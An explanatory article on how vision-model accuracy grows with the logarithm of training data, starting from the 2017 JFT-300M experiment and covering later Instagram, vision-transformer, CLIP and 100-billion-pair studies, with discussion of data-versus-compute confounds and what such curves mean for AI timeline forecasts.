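# Logarithmic scaling of vision performance with training data, and what it implies for AI timelines

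## What it means for accuracy to grow with the logarithm of the data

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) reported that the performance of computer-vision models rises with the logarithm of the number of training images, so each tenfold increase in images adds roughly the same number of points to a test score. Forecasters care about this relationship because they can use it to work out how much data a given score would take, then ask when anyone could gather that much data and afford to train on it. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) made this case for learning curves in general, arguing that anyone who can predict how error falls as data grows can estimate how much data and computing the next advance will require.

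### The terms of a vision experiment

A vision model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the training that the 2017 claim concerns, each image comes with one or more labels, which are the right answers ("apple", "fruit"). The training procedure feeds the model a batch of images, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels.

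Labels for specialised tasks are expensive because someone has to make them by hand, by drawing a box around every object in a photograph, for example. In 2017 the largest collections of images with such boxes held only hundreds of thousands of images. Researchers therefore pre-trained a model on a large general dataset, then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on a smaller dataset for the specific task, though some researchers freeze most of the pre-trained parameters and train only the last part of the model. The tasks they finally test the model on are called downstream tasks. The "data" in the 2017 claim means pre-training data. Gupta (2017), summarising the team's work for Google's research blog in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, left the effect of more task-specific data, such as extra boxes, to future study.

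Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model with 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80%, so its error rate is 20%. Researchers measure gains in percentage points, so a rise from 80% to 83% is a gain of three points, although it removes 15% of the mistakes.

Loss is finer-grained than accuracy because it depends on how much probability the model gave to the right label. If a model raises that probability from 10% to 40% but still ranks a wrong label first, its loss falls but its accuracy doesn't change. Counting answers as right or wrong can also change the shape of a curve. Novikov (2026) points out in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* that an arbitrary pass mark can turn a curve of steadily slowing improvement into an S-shaped one.

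Object detection needs a more elaborate score because the model has to name each object and place a box around it. The usual choice is mean average precision, or mAP. *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) describes how to calculate it. Researchers measure how well each predicted box overlaps the true one by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and they accept the detection if the result passes a threshold such as 0.5. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. As the model reports more detections, including ones it is less confident in, recall rises and precision usually drops. The average precision for one category of object is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall, and mAP is the mean over all categories.

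On COCO, a standard test for detectors, the main score also averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly drawn boxes. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022) calls this version the field's "gold standard". The measure is strict, and a mAP of 37, about what the best 2017 model scored, does not mean that the model found 37% of the objects.

An epoch is one full pass through the training set, so showing a model a million unique images for four epochs makes four million presentations. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a given model, it grows in proportion to the number of presentations, so at a fixed number of epochs, ten times as many images require ten times the compute. When a graph shows accuracy rising with data, part of the rise may therefore come from longer training. Our World in Data's *Scaling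 up AI* also notes that developers typically have to increase data, computing resources and model size together.

### The price of one more point

Logarithmic scaling has a short formula:

A = a + b·log10(D)

A is the score in points, whether accuracy or mAP, and D is the number of training images. The term log10(D) is the power of 10 that gives D, so it is 6 for a million images, 7 for ten million, and 8 for a hundred million. The slope b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in data. The constant a sets the height of the curve. It equals the formula's score for a model trained on one image, since log10(1) is zero, but that value is not meaningful because the formula is supported only over the range of data sizes that have been measured.

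To find the price of one more point, let D′ be the amount of data that raises the score from A to A + 1:

a + b·log10(D′) = a + b·log10(D) + 1

The constant a cancels. Since the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio, what remains is b·log10(D′/D) = 1, and so

D′/D = 10^(1/b)

By the same steps, gaining k points of accuracy requires 10^(k/b) times as much data. The starting amount D cancels out, so this multiple is the same however much data the developer already has.

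If b = 3, accuracy rises three points with each tenfold increase in data. Gaining one point then requires 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as much data, and gaining ten points requires 10^(10/3), or about 2,150, times as much. A developer with one million images would need another 1.15 million to gain a point, while a developer with 100 million would need another 115 million. Gaining ten points from a starting set of 300 million images would require around 650 billion images in total.

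| Slope b (points per tenfold increase) | Data for one more point | Data for ten more points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 billion times |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 100,000 times |
| 3 | 2.15 times | 2,150 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 100 times |
| 10 | 1.26 times | 10 times |

Because the slope b appears in the exponent, a small error in b causes a large error in the estimate of how much data is needed. A forecaster who uses a slope of 3 when the true slope is 2 will underestimate the data needed for a ten-point gain by a factor of about 46. Units also cause errors, because authors do not always say which they are using. A slope of 3 points per tenfold increase in data is the same as 0.9 points per doubling or 1.3 points per unit of the natural logarithm.

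Gupta framed the question behind the 2017 work as whether accuracy would double with ten times the data or hit a plateau. Under the logarithmic formula, each tenfold increase in data adds the same b points, so accuracy neither doubles nor plateaus. Sun and colleagues described this as "modest performance improvements" in return for "exponential increases of the data". That is a fair reading of the formula, and it can encourage both optimists and pessimists.

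### Reading a logarithmic axis

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so the step from 10 million to 100 million images is as wide as the step from 100 million to a billion. Accuracy plots as a straight line with slope b only because the horizontal axis shows x = log10(D), which turns the formula into A = a + b·x.

The choice of data axis affects how progress appears. On an ordinary axis running from zero to 300 million images, measurements at 10, 30 and 100 million all fall in the left-hand third. A logarithmic curve drawn through them climbs steeply and then seems to go flat, though it has no plateau. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of several decades of such graphs, warn that an ordinary data axis can hide small but real gains. A logarithmic axis can mislead in the opposite direction, because the curve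 becomes a straight line that looks like steady progress, and it is easy to forget that each tenfold step to the right requires ten times as much additional data as the last.

What a straight line implies also depends on how many of the graph's axes are logarithmic. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, object that the "log-linear" relationship of the 2017 paper holds only if error would eventually fall to zero. That condition makes a power law straight when both axes are logarithmic. The 2017 graphs had a logarithmic axis for data but an ordinary one for the score, and on such a graph a power law curves whether or not its error approaches zero. "Log-linear" can mean either kind of plot, so a reader has to check both axes before interpreting a straight line. The reader also has to check that the horizontal axis shows the size of the training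 set, because many researchers use "learning curve" for a graph that follows a single model through its training.

### Two rival curves

Viering and Loog list fourteen formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves. Two of them are the logarithm's main rivals. Under a power law, error falls as a fixed power of the data:

E = c·D^(−α)

E is the error, c is a constant and α is the exponent. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in data removes a constant fraction of the remaining error, whereas under logarithmic scaling it removes a constant number of points. Novikov traces the constant-fraction pattern to the engineer T. Wright, who noticed in 1936 that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction.

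The smaller the exponent α, the more data it takes to reduce the error by a given factor. Learning theory often predicts α = 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues found that in real applications it usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times the data when α is 0.35 and about 20,000 times when it is 0.07. The exponent also depends on how error is measured. For one family of image classifiers, they measured 0.31 when only the model's first guess counted and 0.49 when the right label could be anywhere among its top five.

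The other rival is a power law that levels off:

E = E∞ + c·D^(−α)

Here E∞ is the error that would remain after unlimited data, so the highest achievable score on a 100-point scale is 100 − E∞. Wrong labels and ambiguous cases keep this ceiling below 100. As a guide to its usual level, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits ceilings of about 90%, 91% and 95% for language models on three common tests of everyday reasoning and word prediction.

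To see how much the three formulas can differ, suppose a model scores 60 with ten million images and 70 with a hundred million. All three curves below pass exactly through both points.

| Training images | Logarithm | Power law | Curve with a ceiling of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 million | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 billion | 80 | 77.5 | 76 |
| 10 billion | 90 | 83.1 | 79.6 |
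| 100 billion | 100 | 87.3 | 81.8 |
| 1 trillion | 110 | 90.5 | 83.1 |

The last entry for the logarithm is impossible, and Viering and Loog object to the formula for this reason, since a score with an upper limit cannot follow a logarithm forever. They are right, but the objection matters less for near-term forecasts than it may seem. With a slope of 3 and a starting score of 40, the logarithm would reach 100 only after twenty tenfold increases in data. A limit that remote does not help predict the effect of the next two or three tenfold increases. For that, a forecaster needs measurements over a wide range of dataset sizes and a fair comparison of the candidate curves.

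### From a curve to a date

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some stated level, such as doing most of the work that people do. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses the phrase for the time left until AI has "truly transformative effects on the world", and warns that people's dates are hard to compare because they attach different meanings to the usual milestones. One of those milestones is transformative AI, a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most people who encountered this definition imagined far too small a change. On the six measures of human well-being and empowerment that he charted, the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than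 the effects of the Black Death or of either world war. Because the definition concerns effects, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, as Coefficient Giving's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* acknowledges.

A benchmark score is a long way from any of this, and a forecaster who wants to get from one to the other has to take several steps in order:

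1. Read the measurements: which score, which data, and what else changed as the data grew.
2. Choose a formula and extrapolate, which means extending the fitted curve beyond the range in which anyone has measured it.
3. Ask why the curve has its shape, since a known cause gives some reason to expect the shape to last.
4. Decide what counts as more data. Repeated images may be worth less than new ones, and better methods can stretch the same images further. Forecasters express the second effect as effective data, the amount that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance.
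5. Convert the required data into years, using estimates of how fast datasets, computing and methods improve.
6. Connect the score to the ability that the timeline is about. No formula for D supplies this link, and a model can approach the ceiling of a vision benchmark while remaining far from doing most of the work that people do.

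## The 2017 experiment with 300 million images

Between 2012 and 2017, vision researchers moved to deeper models and faster processors, but most kept pre-training on the same collection of photographs, ImageNet. Its standard version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, with labels that people had verified. Sun and colleagues wanted to know how a far larger collection would affect performance. Labelling one by hand looked too expensive. They roughly estimated that asking about each of 1,000 categories for a million images would cost $10 million at one cent a question.

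They used JFT-300M instead, an internal Google dataset closely related to the data behind the company's image search. An algorithm had labelled its 300 million images using web signals, connections between web pages and user feedback. It started with over a billion image-label pairs and kept 375 million that were meant to be the most reliable. These labels cover 18,291 categories. About 20% of them are wrong. For instance, some images labelled as tortoises show tortoise-shell glasses. Nobody knows how many correct labels are missing. The categories also vary greatly in size. There are more than two million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors, and over 3,000 categories have fewer than 100 images each.

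Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Tencent ML-Images* that Google had released neither the images nor the models trained on them, so outside researchers could not rerun the experiment.

### Training and results

The main model was ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer design with extra connections between layers that make very deep models easier to train. Training it for 36 million steps of 32 images each, or about four epochs, took two months on 50 graphics processors. The full schedule was 90 million steps, which would have taken five months at that pace, but the team stopped early for lack of time.

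They then fine-tuned the model on several downstream tasks and compared it with a ResNet-101 pre-trained on ImageNet. They used COCO, the detection test described earlier, and PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 object categories. In the PASCAL VOC segmentation task, the model assigns every pixel to a category, and the score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. For some tasks they also tried a model pre-trained on ImageNet and then on JFT-300M.

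| Downstream task | ImageNet only | JFT-300M | ImageNet, then JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO detection (mAP, averaged over thresholds) | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| PASCAL VOC detection (mAP at threshold 0.5) | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| PASCAL VOC segmentation (mean overlap) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| COCO human pose (average precision) | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| ImageNet classification (accuracy) | 77.5 | 79.2 | not reported |

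A dataset drawn from the web may contain some of the test images. Sun put the overlap at 10% of ImageNet's validation images and 4% of the PASCAL VOC test images in a talk on the work, *Learning from Web-scale Image Data For Visual Recognition*. Removing the near-duplicates barely changed the scores, so memorised test images do not explain the gains.

To see how performance depended on the amount of data, the team drew random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and trained a ResNet-101 on each for four epochs. Detection and segmentation scores both rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of images, with no plateau at 300 million. The relationship was closest to linear when the team froze the pre-trained layers and trained only the last part of the detector.

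The first version of the paper's abstract described performance as something that "increases linearly with orders of magnitude of training data size". The revision changed this to "grows logarithmically". Both phrases describe the same relationship, but a hurried reader could take the first to mean that ten times the data brings ten times the gain. The revision also added the remark about "modest performance improvements" for exponential increases in data.

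Sun and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out what else the gains depended on. In one, they varied the depth of the model. They measured the scores in the rest of this section on 8,000 COCO images they had held out, so the scores differ slightly from the official test scores above.

| Layers in the model | ImageNet | JFT-300M | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 1.9 |
| 101 | 34.5 | 36.8 | 2.3 |
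| 152 | 34.7 | 37.7 | 3.0 |

Going from 101 to 152 layers added just 0.2 points with ImageNet but 0.9 with JFT-300M. Experiments can therefore understate the value of a larger model if the dataset is small, or of a larger dataset if the model is small. The team ran the subset experiment only with ResNet-101, so the slope might be steeper for a deeper model.

The other experiment tested whether the benefit came from the wider range of categories. The team picked the 941 JFT labels that match ImageNet categories, collected the 30 million images carrying at least one of them, and trained a model on those labels alone. It scored 31.2 mAP, compared with 31.9 for a model trained on 30 million images with all 18,000 or so categories. Sun and colleagues called the two models "on par" and attributed the benefit to the number of images. They are probably mostly right, though the 0.7-point difference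 is nearly a third of the 2.3 points that ResNet-101 gained over training on ImageNet, and they gave no margin of error for either score.

### Four sizes and one recipe

The four dataset sizes, between 10 and 300 million images, cover about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is enough to show that the gains had not stopped but too little to identify the shape of the curve. The team gave exact scores for only two sizes, 31.9 mAP with 30 million images and 36.8 with 300 million, and showed the others as points on a graph. These two scores imply a gain of 4.9 points per tenfold increase in data. In *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*, Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018) replotted the results and suggested that falling error might be the better measure, since accuracy has an upper limit. At 100 million images, a power law in the error fitted to the same two scores predicts 34.51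 mAP and the logarithm predicts 34.46, a difference too small for any detection experiment of this kind to measure.

The larger difficulty is that the amount of training grew with the amount of data. Four epochs on 300 million images means thirty times as many image presentations, and thirty times as much compute, as four epochs on 10 million. Reviews tend to leave this out. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), for example, reports that performance grows logarithmically with the size of the pre-training dataset. Fixing the number of epochs, so that compute increased with the dataset, was common. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) noted that Hestness and colleagues had also done so.

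| Training set | Steps | Presentations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million images | 5 million | 160 million |
| JFT, 10 million | 1.2 million | 40 million |
| JFT, 30 million | 3.6 million | 120 million |
| JFT, 100 million | 12 million | 400 million |
| JFT, 300 million | 36 million | 1.2 billion |

The smallest JFT subset had eight times as many images as ImageNet but only a quarter as many image presentations during training. The training schedule put it at a further disadvantage. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, starts high and is lowered to help training converge. Sun and colleagues cut it by a tenth every three million steps and used the same schedule for every subset. Training on 10 million images therefore ended before the first cut, while the full run went through about a dozen. Some of the rise along the curve must come from the models trained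 on more images being closer to fully trained.

The paper contains the numbers for a rough estimate of how much. The team also tested the 300-million-image model partway through its training:

| Steps on JFT-300M | Epochs | COCO mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1.3 | 35.0 |
| 24 million | 2.6 | 36.1 |
| 36 million | 4 | 36.8 |

At 12 million steps, this model had seen about as many images as the 100-million subset's model saw in four epochs, at the same learning rate. The main difference was that this model saw mostly new images, while the subset's model saw each image four times. If the 100-million score lies on the straight line, it is about 34.5, half a point below this model's 35.0. Going from 100 to 300 million images at four epochs raised the score by about 2.3 points. On this estimate, new images account for roughly half a point and longer training for the other 1.8.

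Tripling the amount of training on a fixed set of 300 million images added 1.8 points, or 3.8 points per tenfold increase. When data and training grew together, the gain was 4.9 points per tenfold increase. The difference suggests that the variety of the images contributed about one point per tenfold increase, but an error of a few tenths of a point in the interpolated score would change this estimate a great deal.

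The supply of images can also limit performance, even if it was not the main limit in the 2017 experiment. Longer training may help only while the model still has more to learn from its images, and a model confined to 30 million images might have gained little from another 32 million steps. A full-length run on one of the subsets would have settled this, but the team reported none. A later Google study, *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), varied the length of training for each combination of model and dataset. One of its large models never got below 27% error on 30 million images, however long it trained, but reached 19% on larger sets.

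### The comparison with ImageNet

A forecaster might skip the subsets and compare ImageNet with all of JFT-300M. ResNet-101 improved from 34.5 to 36.8 mAP with 250 times as many images. Since log10(250) is about 2.4, the slope is 2.3 / 2.4, or roughly one mAP point per tenfold increase in data.

That is a fifth of the slope within JFT-300M, and a forecast depends heavily on which slope it uses. A ten-point gain takes about 110 times as much data at 4.9 points per tenfold increase, but ten billion times as much at one point per tenfold.

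A line drawn between the ImageNet and JFT scores reflects label quality and thoroughness of training as well as the number of images. ImageNet's labels were verified by humans, while a fifth of JFT's are wrong. The ImageNet model trained for 150 epochs, until it stopped improving, with settings chosen for that dataset. The JFT model trained for only four of a planned ten epochs. These differences are large enough to reverse the ranking. Training on 30 million JFT images gave 31.9 mAP, 2.6 points lower than training on ImageNet, which has a twenty-fifth as many images. The length of training also mattered for ImageNet, where the score was only 22.2 after three epochs and 27.4 after twelve.

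Wu and colleagues at Tencent trained their own ResNet-101 on ImageNet alone and got 79.0% accuracy with test images of the size Google used, compared with 77.5% for Google's baseline. The 1.5-point difference is almost as large as the 1.7 points that Google gained from 300 million images. On PASCAL VOC detection, their ImageNet baseline scored 80.1 and Google's scored 76.3, so a better training recipe gave 3.8 of the 5.1 points gained in the table above without any extra pre-training data.

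Wu and colleagues then pre-trained on 17.6 million images for 60 epochs, or about a billion image presentations, close to the number in Google's full run. After further training on ImageNet, this model scored 81.5 on PASCAL VOC detection, about the same as the 81.4 from JFT-300M. They took this as proof of their dataset's quality. The result is equally consistent with the number of presentations accounting for much of the 2017 result. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because their labels, settings and fine-tuning all differed from Google's.

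### Did the settings understate the effect of data?

Sun and colleagues warned that their results probably underestimate the impact of data "for all reported image volumes". They had taken their training settings from experience with a million images, and searching properly for better ones at 300 million would have needed far more computing. Gupta repeated the warning in his summary and urged researchers to try a billion images or more, which others soon did.

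The disclaimer is fair, but it applies more to the height of the curve than to its slope. If better settings had raised all four scores by the same amount, one more point would still have required the same increase in data. The slope would be too low only if poor settings hurt the largest dataset most. That is plausible, since 300 million images is furthest from the conditions the settings were made for, and the deeper model's bigger gain is further evidence for it. However, the small subsets were trained only briefly, and training them longer would raise the left end of the line and flatten it. The published results do not show which effect is larger.

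The experiment showed gains on every task the team tried, even with noisy automatic labels, and no sign of leveling off at 300 million images. The researchers whom Sun and colleagues consulted had already expected some gain from a much larger dataset, but the field had spent little time on data compared with models. The experiment is good evidence that more data helps, but much weaker evidence of how much data alone improves performance.

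### The plateau in the Flickr photos

Two years earlier, researchers at Facebook had seen the gains from more data run out. In *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*, Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2015) trained models on 99 million photographs from Flickr. The photographs had no proper labels, so the researchers trained each model to predict words from a photograph's title, caption and hashtags. To test the effect of dataset size, they used a vocabulary of 1,000 words and AlexNet, the seven-layer model whose success in 2012 had started the boom in deep learning. Its word predictions improved well beyond a million photographs but levelled out at around 50 million. The results were similar when the researchers used the features it had learned to classify other images.

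Sun and colleagues offered two explanations for the difference. The first was that the Flickr photographs come from a single site and have noisier labels with a much larger vocabulary, whereas JFT covers the whole web and uses feedback from users to reduce the noise. The second, to which they gave more weight, was that the older models were too small to benefit from so much data. Joulin and colleagues had suspected this too. They found that GoogLeNet easily beat AlexNet when both trained on ImageNet but lost most of its lead on the Flickr photographs, and they attributed this to GoogLeNet having too little capacity.

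The gains from deeper models on JFT-300M support that explanation, as does *Scaling Vision Transformers*, where small models kept a high error rate even with many images. But the 50-layer ResNet still gained 1.9 points from JFT-300M, and nobody trained it on the smaller subsets to see whether its gains were flattening.

A third difference, which the 2017 paper does not discuss, is how long each team trained. The Facebook team halved the learning rate when the error on held-out photographs rose, and stopped only once the rate had become tiny, rather than after a fixed number of epochs. Under these rules, every model was trained on at least 170 million images, counting repeats, however few photographs it had, while the model for the smallest JFT subset was trained on 40 million. Facebook's models with little data therefore had a much better chance to catch up, so the team's curve should flatten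 sooner. Because the photographs, the model and the stopping rule all differed, we can't conclude from the Flickr plateau that data stops helping at 50 million images, or from the JFT line that a larger model was enough to remove the plateau.

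## What larger image collections have shown since

The 2017 curve stopped at 300 million images without levelling off. Within a year a team at Facebook had trained on more than three billion, and by 2025 Google had trained models on 100 billion. Few of these studies used the same test, and many increased the amount of training along with the data, so a forecaster can't simply combine their slopes into one long trend.

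### Billions of Instagram photographs

In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) trained models on between 3.5 million and 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs to predict their hashtags. The models were three sizes of ResNeXt-101, a relative of the ResNet-101 used in 2017, with 43, 88 and 193 million parameters. To test each model, the team froze it and trained a simple classifier on top to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000, 5,000 or 9,000 categories, or to tell 200 species of bird apart.

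Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of photographs, and more steeply for larger models. The gains shrank on the 1,000-category and bird tests, where accuracy was nearing its maximum. On the two harder ImageNet tests, the gains between one billion and 3.5 billion photographs also fell short of the linear trend, although accuracy showed no sign of nearing a maximum. Chance differences in which photographs were sampled are unlikely to explain this shortfall, since models trained on two different random samples of one billion photographs differed by less than 0.1 points.

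The amount of training also grew with the data here, but far more slowly. The team set the number of image presentations by interpolating between two extremes, such as 120 epochs on 1.2 million images and two epochs on 3.5 billion. On those figures, going from 3.5 million to 100 million photographs multiplied the data by 29 but the presentations by only about 2.3. The lower part of this line is therefore better evidence for the value of data alone than the 2017 line, where both grew at the same rate. Between one billion and 3.5 billion photographs, data and presentations both more than tripled, but the gains still shrank.

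Mahajan and colleagues suspected that their models were too small. Using 940 million Instagram photographs and fine-tuning every layer, they reached 85.4% on ImageNet with an 829-million-parameter model, compared with 84.2% for the 193-million-parameter version. Models trained on ImageNet alone stopped improving at about 79.6%, however large they were. ImageNet's labels also limited the scores. When five people reviewed the "wrong" answers and the team accepted any that four of them judged correct, the ImageNet-only model scored 87.5% and the best Instagram model 90.4%.

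The choice of hashtags could matter more than doubling the data. Pre-training on photographs with 1,500 hashtags matched to ImageNet's categories gave a higher score on the 1,000-category test than pre-training on twice as many photographs with a broader set of 17,000 hashtags. On the 9,000-category test, the narrower set gave a score about seven points lower. Pre-training on Instagram instead of ImageNet lowered the score for locating parts of the human body from 67.0 to 65.3, although JFT-300M had helped on that task.

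### Separating more images from more training

*Scaling Vision Transformers* used up to three billion images from JFT-3B, a larger version of JFT-300M, to train models that cut an image into small patches and process them together, much as a language model processes the words in a sentence. Readers can use the paper's tables to compare models that were shown the same number of images in training, counting repeats, but drawn from different numbers of distinct images. The 2017 experiment lacked this comparison.

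The table does this for L/16, the 303-million-parameter model whose error stayed above 27% on 30 million images. The scores are ImageNet accuracy after the team froze the model and fitted a classifier to ten examples per category.

| Presentations | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 million | 49.6 | 49.7 | 50.6 | 49.7 |
| 490 million | 69.3 | 71.4 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
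| 1.6 billion | 72.2 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| 16 billion | 67.2 | 78.7 | 81.0 | 81.5 |

When the model trained on 82 million image presentations, a collection a hundred times larger made no difference. A larger collection helped only once the model had trained long enough to gain what it could from a smaller one. Training for 16 billion presentations on 30 million images, or more than 500 epochs, made the model worse because it overfitted to those images.

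A developer would stop before that happened, so the fairest slope uses the best score at each dataset size. Those scores are 72.2 for 30 million images, 79.5 for 300 million (after eight billion presentations), 81.0 for one billion and 81.5 for three billion. The gain per tenfold increase in images is therefore 7.3 points over the first interval, 2.9 over the second and 1.0 over the third. The last two figures may be slightly low because the model was still improving on the larger sets when training ended, but the gain still shrinks as the dataset grows.

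For small models, performance stays flat as the training set grows. Ti/16, with 5.5 million parameters, scored between 51.6 and 52.2 after the longest training, whether it trained on 30 million images or three billion.

The paper also reports that its largest models still improved when the training data grew from one to three billion images, but its few-shot tables give results for the two largest, with 1.0 and 1.8 billion parameters, only at three billion. The like-for-like evidence in those tables is L/16's half-point gain, which is probably real because it recurred at three training lengths. The 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 84.9, but much of that is due to the model's larger size.

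*Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) estimated a data exponent of about 0.65 for vision transformers on JFT-3B, well above the 0.07 to 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues had found across applications. With an exponent of 0.65, each tenfold increase in data would remove 78% of the error. But L/16's error fell only from 20.5% to 18.5% when the data grew from 300 million to three billion images, so the exponent can describe only the error above a floor that more data can't lower.

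### Tests that stop responding

Some of these floors depend on how far the test is from the pre-training task. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, gathered more than 4,800 experiments with image models that other researchers had trained for their own purposes, on either JFT-300M or a 14-million-image version of ImageNet. They compared each model's accuracy on its pre-training task with its accuracy on downstream tasks, and fitted the best results with

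E_down = k·(E_pre)^α + E∞

E_down and E_pre are the two error rates, k is a constant, and α here relates the two errors to each other, not error to data. E∞ is the downstream error that would remain if the model made no mistakes on its pre-training task. It was well above zero for most tasks. On a few tasks, including recognising tissue types in colorectal slides and land use in aerial photographs, downstream error had already levelled off within the range of existing models.

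Ambiguous test images can't be the whole cause, because E∞ for the same task changed with the pre-training dataset and with the number of examples the classifier received. Abnar and colleagues also trained on between 2% and 100% of JFT-300M, at seven epochs in the main setup, so models given more images also trained for more steps. Adding images, enlarging the model and training longer all moved the results along the same curve for a given task.

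On the tissue slides, the model's middle layers gave better features than its last ones. Abnar and colleagues concluded that performance on a task flattens early when the model lacks the fine-grained features the task needs. If so, such a task needs a different kind of training image, and a plateau on it is weak evidence about the value of data for other tasks.

### Open image-text data

Many newer vision models learn from images paired with text from web pages, so nobody has to label the images. CLIP, a method from OpenAI, trains an image model and a text model together to match each picture with its caption. The trained models can classify images "zero-shot", meaning without labelled examples, by choosing the category name that best fits the picture.

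In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models of five sizes on public collections of 80 million, 400 million and two billion image-text pairs. Each model was shown 3, 13 or 34 billion pairs during training, counting repeats. They fitted power laws to the best model at each level of total compute. Zero-shot ImageNet error fell with an exponent of 0.11, so ten times the compute removed about 22% of the error. The exponent was 0.16 for OpenAI's own CLIP models, which had the same designs but were trained on a private set of 400 million pairs. OpenAI's models improved more slowly at matching images with captions from COCO, with an exponent of 0.05 compared with 0.08 for the models trained on public data. Cherti and colleagues attributed the difference to how each group had selected its pairs.

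Their grid of experiments also shows that a plateau can be misleading. Two smaller models gained nothing, or got worse, when the data grew from 400 million to two billion pairs at 3 or 13 billion presentations. At 34 billion presentations the larger collection was clearly better, so a team that had stopped at 13 billion could have reported that data no longer helped. Similarly, on image retrieval, training a larger model for longer barely helped with 400 million pairs but did help with two billion.

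### One hundred billion pairs

The largest test of data alone comes from Google DeepMind. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew random subsets of one billion and ten billion. They trained every model on 100 billion examples, counting repeats, which meant 100 epochs on the smallest set, ten on the middle one and one on the largest. This kept compute equal, so only the variety of the data changed.

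These are the accuracies of their largest model, which had about 600 million parameters:

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion | First tenfold gain | Second tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 6.6 | −0.5 |
| Bird species, ten examples each | 58.4 | 60.9 | 63.7 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
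| World landmarks, zero-shot | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Dollar Street, locating household photographs | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

On Dollar Street, where the model must identify which part of the world a photograph of household items comes from, performance rose by almost the same amount with each of two tenfold increases in data. The same models had nearly stopped improving on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between training on 10 billion and 100 billion pairs across all the standard benchmarks, which they call Western-centric, but the difference across the culturally diverse tests was significant at the 99% level.

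Rarer languages also gained more than common ones, and the difference in gains widened as the models grew. Telugu, for instance, makes up about 0.036% of the collection, or 3.6 million pairs in 10 billion and 36 million in 100 billion. A model with nothing new to learn about dogs and cars may still have been trained on very few images with Telugu captions.

Some tests do not fit this cultural divide, though. The bird test is in the standard group, yet its second gain was slightly larger than its first, perhaps because many species are rare in web photographs. The landmark test is in the diverse group, but its score rose little.

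The flattening on ImageNet might come from the ceiling on scores or from the size of the model. A score of 75% leaves plenty of room for improvement, though, and Wang and colleagues found only a weak link across languages between high scores and small gains. They also argue that a shortage of parameters would have hurt rare concepts most, whereas those gained the most. This argument is persuasive for rare concepts, but it doesn't rule out that a larger model would also have gained more on ImageNet from the extra data.

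The content of the data mattered more for ImageNet accuracy than its quantity. Cherti and colleagues trained a model on two billion English pairs, with 34 billion presentations in total, and it reached 78.0%. Wang and colleagues trained a model of the same design on 100 billion pairs, and it scored 2.9 points lower. They attribute the lower score to multilingual text, minimal filtering and discarding half of each image's patches to save compute.

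The extra pairs also helped little in a more practical use of the vision models, as part of PaliGemma, a system that produces text about images. In one version of the team's test, the average scores across a range of tasks were 73.6 with 1 billion pairs, 72.7 with 10 billion and 73.9 with 100 billion.

### Learning from images alone

Self-supervised models need neither labels nor captions. They train on tasks built from the image itself, such as filling in hidden patches. In 2019, Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues scaled two such methods to 100 million images in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* and concluded that the training tasks were too easy to make full use of so much data.

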